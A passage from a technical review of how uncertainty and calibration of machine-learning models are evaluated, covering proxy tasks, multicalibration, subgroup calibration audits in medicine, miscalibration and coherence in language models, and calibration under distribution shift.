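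Selective prediction agreed with regret much better, and it needs only ordinary labels, but the agreement depends on the data. On CIFAR-10H, about 69% of the typical model's expected loss was regret, so ranking inputs by total loss or by regret gave nearly the same result. On one set of plant photos, models trained on the full spread of labels had a regret share of only 23%, and the correlation between the two rankings fell to 0.25. Selective prediction therefore becomes a less reliable measure of regret as a model improves.

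In theory, a method with separate estimates of A and E could combine them according to the theorem. On the two datasets where combining them had the most room to help, the typical method's best combination came only 4% and 9% closer to the best achievable results than its best single estimate.

### Red wine and white wine

Wizgall and colleagues found much closer agreement in one experiment, then showed why it was fragile. They trained 17 methods on chemical measurements of white wines and checked whether epistemic uncertainty was higher for red wines than for white wines held out of training. They compared the resulting ranking of the methods with the one from their simulated tasks, where they knew the correct uncertainty. Kendall's W, their measure of agreement, is 1 for two identical rankings and about 0.5 for two unrelated ones.

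Agreement was 0.89, equivalent to a rank correlation of 0.78. But most red wines are chemically far from white ones, so a simple measure of distance from the training data also detected the reds almost perfectly. When Wizgall and colleagues repeated the test with red and white wines at similar distances from the training data, agreement fell to between 0.49 and 0.64.

| Source of the score | AUROC, all wines | AUROC, matched distance |
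|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process with a second process for noise | 0.979 | 0.534 |
| Bayesian linear regression | 0.979 | 0.485 |
| Ensemble of neural networks | 0.968 | 0.666 |
| Evidential network | 0.482 | 0.569 |
| Distance from the training data | 0.982 | 0.537 |
| Classifier trained on both kinds of wine | 0.997 | 0.954 |

The matched wines still differed in their combinations of measurements, so a model that had seen both kinds could easily tell them apart (last row). The correct epistemic uncertainty was still higher for the reds, but the Gaussian process, one of the two best methods in the simulated tasks, barely responded to this difference. The ensemble moved from sixth place to first, although its estimates for white wines were less accurate.

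Agreement between the two rankings therefore depends on which unfamiliar inputs the tester picks. If those inputs are far from the training data, methods whose uncertainty grows with distance score better. This can be a reasonable test of epistemic uncertainty when that uncertainty comes mainly from distance, but the tester usually can't confirm that it does without knowing the correct uncertainty.

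A mistake in the test set can matter even more. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found that one benchmark's supposedly unfamiliar inputs included a class the model had been trained on. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326, which is worse than chance, to 0.911.

### Other benchmarks

An earlier paper, *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024), compared 19 methods on 13 tasks, using CIFAR-10 and the much larger image collection ImageNet, and found that no method was best at everything. The best method for detecting distorted ImageNet photos had been trained on distortions of that same strength, and its advantage vanished when the distortions were one level stronger. It also could not distinguish right from wrong answers on ordinary photos. For nine of the 13 tasks, the methods' rankings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet had a correlation below 0.5, so success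 on small photos was a poor guide to success on larger ones.

Mucsányi and colleagues also found that estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty were nearly interchangeable. For all twelve methods that split their uncertainty this way, the two estimates had a rank correlation of at least 0.78 on ImageNet. They concluded that the methods had failed to separate the two kinds. Paplhám and colleagues object that the true values can also be correlated, and found a correlation of 0.87 between them on CIFAR-10H. The objection is strong for CIFAR-10, where Mucsányi and colleagues reported a similar correlation, 0.88 or more, for eleven of the twelve methods. It is weaker for ImageNet, where the unavoidable correlation due to the data was estimated to be at most 0.45.

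The probly benchmark, by Hofman and colleagues, gives further reason to doubt that active learning is a good test of uncertainty estimates. On two datasets of tabular records, no method beat an ordinary network that selected the examples for which its two most likely answers had the closest probabilities. Most didn't even beat an ordinary network trained on randomly chosen examples. Total uncertainty worked better than its epistemic part, perhaps because aleatoric uncertainty is high near the boundary between two answers, where labels are informative. On CIFAR-10, ensembles did best, but mainly because they were more accurate. Even when trained on randomly chosen examples, they matched a single network trained on examples it had selected.

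In earlier active learning experiments, reported in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) found instead that a measure of epistemic uncertainty based on the error rate consistently beat the alternatives. This conflict is a reason not to generalise from either set of experiments. In both studies, the best measure depended on the task.

### When the proxy is the actual job

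The proxy tasks are still useful. Wizgall and colleagues acknowledge that OOD detection is the right test for an estimator whose purpose is to detect unfamiliar inputs. For example, a hospital may need to stop a model from reading scans of a body part it was never trained on, even if some of its answers would be right by luck. For this purpose, the correct target is the density ratio rather than regret.

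The test should use the kinds of unfamiliar inputs that the system is likely to meet. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that detectors trained on labelled examples of familiar and unfamiliar inputs tend to do better than others, but need complete and accurate labels. They can also miss inputs unlike their examples. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but often failed to reject hamsters and mice.

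The tester also needs to know how common unfamiliar inputs are, because AUROC does not reflect this. Suppose one scan in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector flags 95% of unfamiliar scans and 5% of ordinary ones. Among 100,000 scans, it would flag 95 unfamiliar and 4,995 ordinary scans, so fewer than 2% of its warnings would be correct. The hospital would have to decide whether catching those 95 scans justifies checking all 5,090 that were flagged.

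Sometimes the hospital would rather have a model that works on images from a new scanner than one that flags them all, and training for one of these aims can hurt the other. When Li and colleagues trained a network to be uncertain on a varied set of unfamiliar images, it got better at detecting most kinds of new object, but its accuracy on altered versions of familiar objects fell by more than 10%.

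Active learning is likewise the right test for a hospital that wants to spend a labelling budget well. The hospital can hide the labels of scans it has already annotated, let each method choose which labels to reveal, and compare the accuracy of the retrained models. The comparison should include random selection with the same kind of model, because otherwise a more accurate model could make a useless selection rule look good.

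## Failures that an average calibration score cannot show

Suppose a model reports 90% confidence on each of 10,000 cases, of which 9,000 are common and 1,000 are rare. The results (invented here) might look like this:

| Cases | Number | Confidence | Accuracy | Errors implied by the confidence | Actual errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 9,000 | 90% | 91% | 900 | 810 |
| Rare | 1,000 | 90% | 81% | 100 | 190 |
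| All | 10,000 | 90% | 90% | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The model is nine points overconfident on rare cases, which it gets wrong nearly twice as often as its confidence implies. It is one point underconfident on common cases, which are nine times as numerous. Because all the cases share one bin, these errors cancel and the expected calibration error (ECE) is exactly zero.

Recalibration can't fix this, because the model gives both kinds of case the same confidence. A proper scoring rule does penalize the problem, but only slightly. Reporting 91% for common cases and 81% for rare ones would lower the Brier score from 0.0900 to 0.0891.

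A tester who knows which cases are rare can find the problem easily. A random test set of 1,000 cases would contain about 100 rare ones. The stated confidence implies about 10 errors among them, give or take 3, but the tester would see about 19.

Miscalibration is much harder to find when nobody knows which patients it affects. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) calls a model strongly calibrated if its probabilities are right for every combination of the patient characteristics the model uses, and considers this unachievable in practice. As a compromise, it suggests separate calibration plots for chosen subgroups.

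### Calibration in many groups at once

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, proposed a more demanding compromise, multicalibration. It requires that for every group in a large collection, and for every probability v that the model states,

|v − average true probability among group members given v| ≤ α,

where α is the tolerated error. The definition allows exceptions for a small share of each group. If the collection includes the rare cases above, the model fails for any α below 0.09.

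A model can be calibrated within a few large groups and still misjudge individuals in them. Suppose a bank gives every member of a poor community the same low probability of repaying a loan, equal to the community's average. Its predictions are calibrated for that community, but it turns away the members who would reliably repay. Multicalibration rules this out if a simple rule applied to the bank's data can identify those members.

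Each group in the collection must make up at least a share γ of the population, and a rule of limited complexity, such as a combination of four attributes or a small decision tree, must be able to determine who belongs to it. Without the requirement for such a rule, an auditor could wait for the outcomes and then assemble a group of people who did better than predicted. Some of them would have been lucky, and no model could have identified them in advance. The groups can overlap and don't have to involve race or sex.

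Testing more groups makes it more likely that at least one will do badly by chance. If a model's true accuracy is 90% in each of 1,000 separate groups, and each group has 100 cases, the worst group will usually show at least 20 errors instead of the expected 10. That is about the same error rate as in the rare cases above. The tester therefore needs more data from every group to measure error rates precisely enough to tell real failures from bad luck.

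Fortunately, the amount of data grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that their training method needs at most a number of cases proportional to

ln(number of groups) / (α^5.5 × γ^1.5).

With 20 yes-or-no facts about each patient, there are 77,520 groups defined by four of those facts. With 40 facts, there are almost 19 times as many groups, but the bound rises by only about a quarter. Halving the smallest group size multiplies the bound by 2.8, and halving the tolerated error multiplies it by 45.

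The multicalibration algorithm repeatedly finds a group and a stated probability where the predictions are off, and shifts them. Large shifts also make the predictions more accurate, so multicalibration adds almost no squared error. Gopalan and Hu describe how, with a rich enough collection of groups, one multicalibrated model can do about as well as any model in a reference class under many different loss functions. This would help if several hospitals that weigh errors differently shared the model.

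The guarantee doesn't cover groups smaller than γ or groups that the recorded data can't identify. Patients with a disease that affects one patient in 1,000 could easily be left out for both reasons.

### Testing whether a failing group exists

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2023), in *Is this model reliable for everyone?*, ask only whether any badly calibrated group exists, which takes much less data than correcting the model for every group. To check whether a model underestimates anyone's risk by more than a chosen tolerance, the tester proceeds as follows:

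1. Split the labelled cases into two parts.
2. On the first part, train several models to predict the risk model's errors from patient characteristics.
3. Sort the patients in the second part, starting with those whose risk these models expect to be most underestimated.
4. Go down the list, multiply each patient's actual error (beyond the tolerance) by the predicted one, and keep a running total. Record its highest point.
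5. Simulate outcomes for a risk model whose errors are exactly at the tolerance, and repeat the calculation many times. If the real peak is higher than 95% of the simulated ones, conclude that a failing group exists.

If such a group exists and the error models have identified it, its members come first, so the total rises steeply and then levels off or falls after the last member. Splitting the data guards against chance findings, because a pattern that appeared by luck in the first part is unlikely to recur in the second.

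Feng and colleagues applied the test to a model that predicts death within a year for patients at a San Francisco hospital. They trained the model on 250,000 patients and audited it on 4,000 to 8,000 others, with a tolerance of 2.5 percentage points. The test's detection rate reached 100%, more than five times that of the alternatives. After the test identified age and predicted risk as the most important characteristics, Feng and colleagues plotted calibration by age and found that the model underestimated risk for patients under 60 whose predicted risk was above 40%.

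Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because the error models may miss a group. In Feng and colleagues' simulations, tree-based error models were poor at finding the remaining errors of a tree-based risk model, probably because both fit the same kinds of pattern. A tester should therefore use several kinds of error model.

### A skin-cancer model that ranked everyone well

Dominique, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking*, used this test on the model that won a 2020 contest to detect melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, in photos. AUROC here is the probability that a random melanoma gets a higher risk than a random harmless lesion. On the contest's test images, it barely varied between groups:

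| Patients | Lesions | Melanomas | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 5,306 | 67 | 0.942 |
| 50 or over | 5,676 | 194 | 0.951 |
| Women | 4,727 | 90 | 0.946 |
| Men | 6,255 | 171 | 0.951 |

The calibration test found that the model overestimated risk for some patients and underestimated it for others, though judged by AUROC alone it would seem to work about equally well for everyone. The peak of the running total was 127.33 for overestimation and 8.45 for underestimation, so Dominique and colleagues conclude that overestimation was the bigger problem. To see which characteristics mattered, they shuffled each one among the patients and measured how far the peak fell. Apart from the model's own prediction, age mattered most for both overestimation and underestimation.

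These results don't show how large the errors were. The tolerance was zero, so with almost 11,000 images even a small error could make the model fail the test, and the peaks don't translate into percentage points. A model that overstated everyone's risk equally would also fail, so only the importance of age is evidence of a subgroup problem. The study doesn't establish which ages the model gets wrong.

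The false-alarm counts that Dominique and colleagues also cite as evidence of overestimation, 3,157 for the winner and 2,469 for the runner-up, don't support that conclusion. The researchers set each model's threshold to catch 95% of melanomas, so the number of false alarms depends only on how well the model ranks lesions, not on whether its probabilities are too high.

They repeated the audit on 603 images from a New York cancer centre, and AUROC fell to 0.850 in this new population. Age was again the most important characteristic, and skin type was not a strong factor. However, only 22 of the lesions were from patients with the fourth of six skin types, and none from patients with the two darkest. The audit therefore provides almost no evidence about how well calibrated the model is for people with dark skin.

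At the threshold that caught 96% of the melanomas in these images, the model correctly cleared 54% of harmless lesions in patients under 65 but only 24% in older patients. The worse result for older patients may not be a calibration error. Melanomas made up 21% of their lesions and 10% of younger patients', so even correct probabilities could put more of the older patients' harmless lesions above the threshold. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues make the same point about rain. If it rains on 80% of days in one city and 20% in another, and nothing distinguishes the days in advance, correct forecasts will give an 80% chance of rain on the first city's sunny days and a 20% chance on the second's.

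### Searching without named groups

Patients can be grouped by age and sex, but the questions people ask a language model have no equally obvious groups. In *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) search for miscalibrated regions without predefined groups. They first compute each case's signed error, the outcome (1 or 0) minus the confidence. A small neural network then maps each case to a point in a new space, and the method estimates the miscalibration at each point by averaging the signed errors of its neighbours, giving closer ones more weight.

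The network learns to place the cases so that these averages are as far from zero as possible. If overconfident and underconfident cases are neighbours, their errors cancel, so the network has to separate them. It could also move the averages away from zero by giving each case its own neighbourhood, but each average would then be a single case's error, which is mostly chance. The method therefore penalises neighbourhoods whose total weight is below a minimum. It chooses its other settings by checking whether adding the estimated errors to the confidences improves the Brier score on separate validation cases.

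In a synthetic test, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar generated 10,000 cases in three clusters. The model's confidence was correct in one cluster, too high in another and too low in the third. Where the model said 70%, for example, the true probability was 70%, 46% or 86%, depending on the cluster. The overall reliability diagram looked nearly perfect because the errors cancelled. The method they tested estimated these errors without access to the clusters or the true probabilities, and its estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the true errors on held-out cases. It also estimated smoothly varying errors well, except where they were small and changed direction rapidly.

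They then tested twelve language models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on four benchmarks. One contains medical exam questions, two contain general multiple-choice questions, and in the fourth, the model has to identify which of two chatbot replies a person preferred. All twelve were base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, so the results may not apply to the chatbots people use.

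For each of the 48 pairs of model and benchmark, the method marked one region as overconfident and another as underconfident. In 18 pairs, the calibration error in the worse region was at least 6 percentage points higher than the overall error. In those pairs, the worse region contained 41% of the test cases on average, so these failures were not confined to a few unusual questions.

The other 30 pairs had smaller gaps or none. On the medical questions, the smallest Llama model had a gap of 8.4 points in a region containing 39% of the questions, while all three Qwen models had gaps close to zero. A hospital would therefore have to run the search on the model it plans to use.

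Adding a correction based on the estimated errors reduced miscalibration in the marked regions more consistently than temperature scaling or isotonic regression did. This comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the same method was used to choose the regions. But the methods were scored on held-out cases, and the two older ones apply the same correction to all cases with equal confidence.

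### Telling a real region from chance

A search that can draw its own regions will find something even in random data. To measure this, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar shuffled the outcomes of the training and validation cases and reran the whole search 20 times for each of six pairs:

| Benchmark and model | Gap with real outcomes (points) | Average gap with shuffled outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred replies, Ministral 3 14B | 11.7 | 0.0 |
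| Preferred replies, Ministral 3 3B | 4.9 | 0.0 |
| Preferred replies, Qwen3 1.7B | 8.3 | 4.0 |
| Preferred replies, Qwen3 8B | 13.5 | 6.3 |
| General questions, Llama 3.2 3B | 12.4 | 2.5 |
| Medical questions, Llama 3.2 1B | 8.4 | 0.0 |

The real gap was larger every time. Repeating the search with different random starting points also gave similar estimates, with correlations between 0.81 and 0.98. Both results suggest that the regions in these six pairs are real.

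However, the 6.3-point result for Qwen3 8B exceeds the 6-point threshold for including a pair among the 18. Some of it may not be noise. After shuffling, a case with 95% confidence is no more likely to turn out as predicted than one with 55%, so the search can learn to pick out confident cases, which may really be worse calibrated than the rest. But an ordinary reliability diagram would also show this miscalibration. A gap of just over 6 points is therefore weak evidence of a hidden region unless the tester has also run the shuffled version for that pair.

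One of the 18 pairs is especially doubtful. On the harder set of general questions, the smallest Gemma model had a gap of 11.0 points, with a 95% bootstrap interval from 6.9 to 14.8. But the region contained 0.7% of about 1,200 test questions, or roughly eight questions. Even a perfectly calibrated model would typically show a large calibration error on eight questions, and resampling them doesn't remove this bias. (For the same reason, even true probabilities had a positive multicalibration error in Dai and colleagues' simulations.)

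The safest check is to keep the region's boundary fixed and measure calibration inside it on new cases. Software can do this because the method assigns every new case an estimated error, but staff can't easily do it because the regions come without descriptions. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar found that one set of regions mixed questions on different subjects, so a warning such as "don't trust it on law" would not have described the problem.

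### Confidence on related questions

A model's confidence can also be inconsistent between related questions, and comparing individual answers with outcomes would not reveal this. Suppose a model assigns 90% confidence to its answer about who directed a film and, given that name, 80% confidence to its answer about where the director was born. If it can find the birthplace only through these two steps, it should assign 72% confidence to its answer when asked where the film's director was born.

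In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) tested this kind of coherence on two-step questions. They asked a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model each full question, then asked only the second step, with the correct answer to the first supplied. The second version should be easier, so they expected confidence to stay the same or rise. They compared three measures of confidence: the model's stated probability, the probability it gave to "True" when shown its own answer, and the share of 16 sampled answers that agreed.

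With sampling, confidence fell on the easier version of 31.0% of the questions. This happened only 4.9% of the time with methods that almost always reported near-certainty, because confidence close to 100% has little room to fall. It would never happen with an estimator that gave every question the same confidence.

The two methods that looked coherent did badly on other tests. A model's confidences in different answers to the same factual question should add up to 1. The average deviation from 1 was 5.1 for stated probabilities and 4.1 for the "True" method, as if the model had been certain of five or six conflicting answers. Their AUROCs for telling right answers from wrong ones were 0.56 and 0.60, compared with 0.83 for sampling. A hospital that chose the method with the fewest falls in confidence would therefore have chosen one that was much worse than sampling at finding errors.

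Better calibrated models weren't reliably more coherent. Matta and colleagues compared a Llama model with a version further trained on human preferences. The further-trained version had a lower calibration error (0.325, down from 0.365), but its deviations from the multiplication rule in the film example were 15% larger. Asking a smaller Llama model to reason step by step improved both calibration and coherence, but its confidence was still about as sensitive to rewording. These comparisons used only 200 questions per task.

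The 31% doesn't prove that the model's beliefs are incoherent. Sampling measures how often a model gives an answer, and Matta and colleagues acknowledge that they only assume this frequency equals the model's degree of belief. They sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which makes likely words more likely. For one-word answers, this means squaring the probabilities and rescaling them to sum to one. Suppose a model gives its best answer to the full question a probability of 50% and five others 10% each, then gives the two possible answers to the easier question 55% and 45%. Its top probability rises from 50% to 55%, but the share of samples with the top answer falls from 83% to 60%.

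With only 16 samples, measured confidence can also fall by chance. If the true share were 70% for both versions of a question, the second measured share would be lower than the first about 42% of the time. Matta and colleagues argue that noise isn't the explanation, because sensitivity to rewording increased as they took more samples. But that result came from a different test and doesn't show how many of the falls in confidence were due to chance.

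A fall in confidence can be rational. Suppose a model wrongly identifies the film's director as French and assigns France a 90% probability. If the prompt then gives the real director's name, about which the model has little information, it might assign no country more than 30%. The hint makes the question easier to answer correctly, but it also removes the mistaken basis for the model's earlier confidence. So some of the 31% may reflect errors about the first step, even if sampling measured the model's confidence perfectly.

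Whatever the cause, software that breaks a task into steps shouldn't multiply these confidences to estimate the probability that the whole task will succeed. Its developers would have to measure the success rate of complete tasks instead. If a hospital only needs to decide which individual answers a doctor should check, discrimination matters more than coherence, and sampling discriminated best of the three methods.

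## Tests under changed conditions

A test on held-out data shows how a model does on more cases from the same source. The next hospital may have older patients, a different scanner or fewer cases of the disease. Researchers call such a difference between the test data and the data in use distribution shift. There are three basic kinds:

- **A new input mix.** Some kinds of case become more common, but similar cases still have similar outcomes. Take the invented model that reported 90% confidence on every case and was right on 91% of common cases and 81% of rare ones. If rare cases rose from a tenth of the total to half, its accuracy would fall from 90% to 86%, but its confidence would stay the same.
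- **A new base rate.** The disease becomes more or less common, but ill patients still look like earlier ill patients, and healthy patients like earlier healthy ones.
- **A new relation between input and outcome.** For example, a new drug might let most patients survive a tumour that used to kill them. The scans would look the same, but the old survival estimates would be too low.

Real shifts usually combine these. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* lists disease prevalence, referral patterns, treatment, record-keeping, scanners and laboratory tests among the differences between hospitals.

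### A change in prevalence alone

Suppose 30% of patients at hospital A have a disease, compared with 5% at hospital B. At both hospitals, a certain pattern appears on the scans of 70% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones. Among 1,000 patients at each hospital, the numbers are:

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 300 | 50 |
| Ill patients with the pattern | 210 | 35 |
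| Healthy patients with the pattern | 140 | 190 |
| Share of patients with the pattern who are ill | 60% | 16% |

A model calibrated at hospital A gives every patient with a certain pattern a 60% risk, which is almost four times the actual risk at hospital B. But the model still separates ill patients from healthy ones as well as it did at hospital A, so a tester who checked only AUROC would miss the error.

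If the developer knows the new prevalence, they can correct the probabilities without any new labels. Writing a probability p as odds, p / (1 − p),

new odds = old odds × (odds of disease at B / odds of disease at A).

Here that gives odds of 1.5 × 0.053 / 0.429 = 0.18, or a probability of 16%. The correction is only right if ill patients look the same at both hospitals and healthy patients do too. A specialist centre may see more advanced disease than a screening clinic, which would break this assumption.

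### Corrupted images

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) reported the first large comparison of uncertainty methods under distribution shift. The researchers trained image classifiers on clean photos, then tested them on photos with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths each. The distortions didn't change the right answers, so they could still calculate expected calibration error (ECE).

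They compared an ordinary network, temperature scaling, dropout, ensembles of ten networks, and Bayesian methods that learn a distribution over some or all of a network's weights. This table shows the ECE of four methods, in percentage points, across the 80 distorted versions of each test set:

| Method | CIFAR-10: lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | ImageNet: lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
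|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 5.7 | 12.7 | 28.8 | 5.7 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 2.2 | 4.9 | 18.0 | 3.1 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Dropout | 2.1 | 3.4 | 17.4 | 1.7 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| Ensemble | 3.1 | 3.7 | 11.0 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling had a lower error than the ensemble at the lower quartile but a much higher error at the upper quartile. A developer who chose between them using clean or slightly distorted photos could easily have picked the worse method for badly distorted ones. The temperature is fitted on clean photos, so it corrects only the overconfidence found there. If blur then lowers accuracy faster than confidence, the correction is too small.

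Recalibration could make calibration worse. In a test on predicting clicks on adverts, the researchers imitated shift by replacing some of the input categories with random ones. The median expected calibration error was 11.3 points with temperature scaling and 9.7 without it.

Ensembles did best overall but were still far from safe. One test used bacterial DNA, including samples from kinds of bacteria absent from the training data. Even the best method was right on fewer than 65% of the samples for which it reported at least 90% confidence.

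### Intervals under more realistic shifts

Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023), in *How Reliable Is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, tested models that predict a number from an image. They adjusted each method's 90% intervals to cover exactly 90% of a validation set, then measured interval coverage on images from different conditions. For five standard methods, including conformal prediction and ensembles, they found:

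| Prediction | Training images | Test images | Interval coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth of an area | Some African countries | Other African countries | 82–89% |
| Volume of a heart chamber | After contraction | Before contraction | 60–80% |
| Size of a skin lesion | Austria | Australia | At most about 82% |
| Area of cell nuclei in tissue | Two datasets | A third, from another institution | 55–70% for most methods |
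| Area covered by buildings | Two American cities | Rural Europe | At most about 81% |

No method reached 90% on any of the real-image datasets. Conformal prediction's guarantee didn't help because it doesn't extend to a new population.

In a simulated test, models trained to count cells in images with 50 to 150 cells had to count between 1 and 200. An ensemble's coverage, the share of its intervals that contained the true count, fell to about 59%. If the counts were evenly spread, about half of the test images were within the training range. If the intervals still covered 90% of those, they covered only about 27% of the others.

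Gustafsson and colleagues also let models decline images that looked unfamiliar. On the simulated cells, this raised one model's coverage from 54% to 89%, but the model declined nearly half of the images. On the heart images, the same rule declined 29% but raised coverage only from 73% to 75%. The researchers don't know why it worked so much better on simulated images. Few hospitals would train a model only on contracted hearts, so the heart test is harsher than most real changes. Still, it shows that a rule can reject many images and still leave many bad intervals.

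### What has changed with newer models

Newer image models don't always become worse calibrated under shift. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three newer networks with three older ones on ImageNet. The newer ones were underconfident on ordinary test photos. One of them, ConvNeXt, was 86.2% accurate with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 9.4 points, while an older network was 81.8% accurate with an ECE of 3.8 points. On a newly collected set of similar photos, ECE fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points for the newer networks and rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points for the older ones.

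The improvement comes from two errors that partly cancel. For example, a network might have 77% confidence and 86% accuracy on clean photos. If distortion lowers its confidence to 65% and its accuracy to 66%, it looks well calibrated. But if the developer had first recalibrated it on clean photos, adding nine points to its confidence, it would be eight points overconfident on the distorted ones. Similarly, at the two strongest levels of distortion, the ECE of EVA, one of the newer networks, was 1.8 and 3.4 points higher with temperature scaling than without it.

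A hospital can't count on such errors cancelling out. Hekler and colleagues also found that results on ImageNet were a poor guide to results on medical images. On four biomedical datasets, convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers, whether the designs were old or new.

*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) tested 420 classifiers on shifts such as new mammography scanners, new sources of chest X-rays and new tissue stains. Networks fine-tuned from foundation models, which developers pretrain on large collections of images, were better calibrated than networks trained from scratch. Ensembles helped, as they had in 2019. Methods designed for shift didn't necessarily beat simpler ones.

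For single networks, the most effective remedy was adding a few unrelated images, such as photos of textures, to the recalibration data. This probably works by lowering the model's overall confidence. Roschewitz and colleagues found that better calibration under shift often came with worse calibration on familiar images, so a hospital may have to decide which matters more.

Average calibration error under shift can now be quite small. *M-PFT* (2026) reports an average ECE of 2.0 points across four altered versions of ImageNet for a vision-language model trained with its method, compared with 3.0 for the paper's baseline and 3.9 for a zero-shot model, which had no training on the task.

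For language models, the results depend on whether the task becomes harder or easier. *SCOPE* (2026) tests models that judge which of two answers is better and decline when they are too uncertain. With a threshold chosen on an easy benchmark, the error rate rose to as much as 20% on harder ones, against a target of 10%. With a threshold chosen on a harder benchmark, the error rate on the easy one was 3.5% to 6.7%, safely below the target, but the model declined more often than necessary.

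The average results in *The Art of Saying "Maybe"* (2025) seem more reassuring. Across six datasets of questions about images, 90% prediction sets covered the right answer 93.5% of the time when the threshold came from the same dataset, and 92.8% when it came from another. But the prediction sets often covered more than the target to begin with. On one dataset they already covered 98%, so they could lose several points and still reach 90%. Coverage fell below 90% in 6 of the 30 transfers between datasets, including on a set of medical questions, and the lowest figure was 83%.

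Calibration can fail even when a method is fitted to one set of maths problems and tested on another. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports a method that was well calibrated on the data it was fitted to, but did worse than the model's raw token probabilities on a different set of maths problems. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models to state their confidence on maths problems and tested them on science and trivia. Its method had lower calibration error than the alternatives, but still showed clear deviations from perfect calibration.

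### Why old labels cannot certify a new setting

Suppose a developer has thousands of labelled scans from hospital A and thousands of unlabelled ones from hospital B. The model assigns an 80% risk of illness to scans with a certain shadow, and 80% of the patients at A with such scans were ill. At B, the figure might also be 80%, or it might be 30% because a harmless local infection causes the same shadow.

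The developer's data would be the same in both situations. Any calculation using only these data would give the same answer in both, so it can't guarantee that the model is calibrated at B. More scans wouldn't help unless some were labeled scans from B.

Without such labels, the developer has to make an assumption about how the hospitals differ. If only the prevalence changes, the odds formula above gives the right correction. If the two populations, including outcomes, differ in at most 5% of cases, 90% intervals will still cover at least 85% of outcomes at B. Unlabelled scans can disprove some assumptions, for instance by revealing a kind of scan that never occurred at A, but they can't show that a given scan implies the same probability of disease at both hospitals.

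*Towards Distribution-Shift Uncertainty Estimation for Inverse Problems with Generative Priors* (2025) points out that labelled data from the new setting is often unavailable when a system goes into use. For CT imaging, it proposes reconstructing the image several times from different parts of the measurements. If the reconstructions disagree, the patient may be unlike the training data. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the reconstructions could all share the same mistake.

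A small labelled sample from B often works better. If the model assigns 90% confidence to each of 200 cases, chance typically moves the measured accuracy by about 2 points, so a fall to 80% would be obvious.

### Reweighting the old cases

If only the input mix changes, a developer can give more weight to the old cases that resemble the new ones. Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues introduced this method, weighted conformal prediction, in 2019. It works as follows:

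1. For each held-out case, estimate how common such inputs are in the new setting, divided by how common they are in the old one. This ratio is the case's weight.
2. Calculate the new case's weight in the same way, and include it in the total.
3. Sort the held-out cases by the size of the model's error, smallest first.
4. Add up their weights in that order until they reach 90% of the total. The error at that point sets the width of the 90% interval.

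In the earlier blood pressure example, a fifth of the patients had kidney disease, and the model's errors were three times as large for them. Intervals of ±12 mmHg covered 90% of all patients. At a new hospital where half the patients have kidney disease, the same intervals would cover only 78%. The weighted method gives patients with kidney disease a weight of 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 and the others 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625. This widens the intervals to about ±19 mmHg and restores 90% coverage. That 90% is still an average of nearly 100% for patients without kidney disease and 80% for those with it.

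The guarantee depends on three assumptions:

- Similar inputs have the same distribution of outcomes in both settings.
- Every kind of input in the new setting also occurs in the old one.
- The weights are right. Developers usually have to estimate them, for example by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones.

Weighting also makes the data less informative. By a common rule of thumb, the 1,000 weighted cases in the example are about as informative as 640 unweighted ones. If only 10 of the 1,000 had kidney disease, the full set would be about as informative as 40. If a new case carries more than a tenth of the total weight, its 90% interval is infinitely wide.

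*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tested three ways of moving an answer threshold between two sets of open questions: weighting, using labelled examples from the new set, and combining those examples with the old ones. None could certify a threshold that let the model answer any questions, so the error rate stayed within its limit but the system was useless.

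### Moving a medical model to another hospital

In medicine, testing a finished model on patients from elsewhere is called external validation. In a strict version, the model is left unchanged. For example, *Interpretable machine learning models using early dynamic clinical features* tested a model for patients with septic shock on a second intensive-care database without retraining it, recalibrating it or adjusting its threshold.

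When a model is used in a new setting, its ranking of cases often holds up better than its calibration. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* describes a model that predicts which thyroid cancers won't respond to radioactive iodine. In outside patients, its AUROC, which measures ranking, was close to 0.90, but it predicted about 163 cases for every 100 that occurred. Its calibration slope was 0.304, where 1 is ideal and lower values mean that the probabilities are too extreme. Leaving aside the general overprediction, a predicted risk of 90% at that slope corresponds to an actual risk of about 66%.

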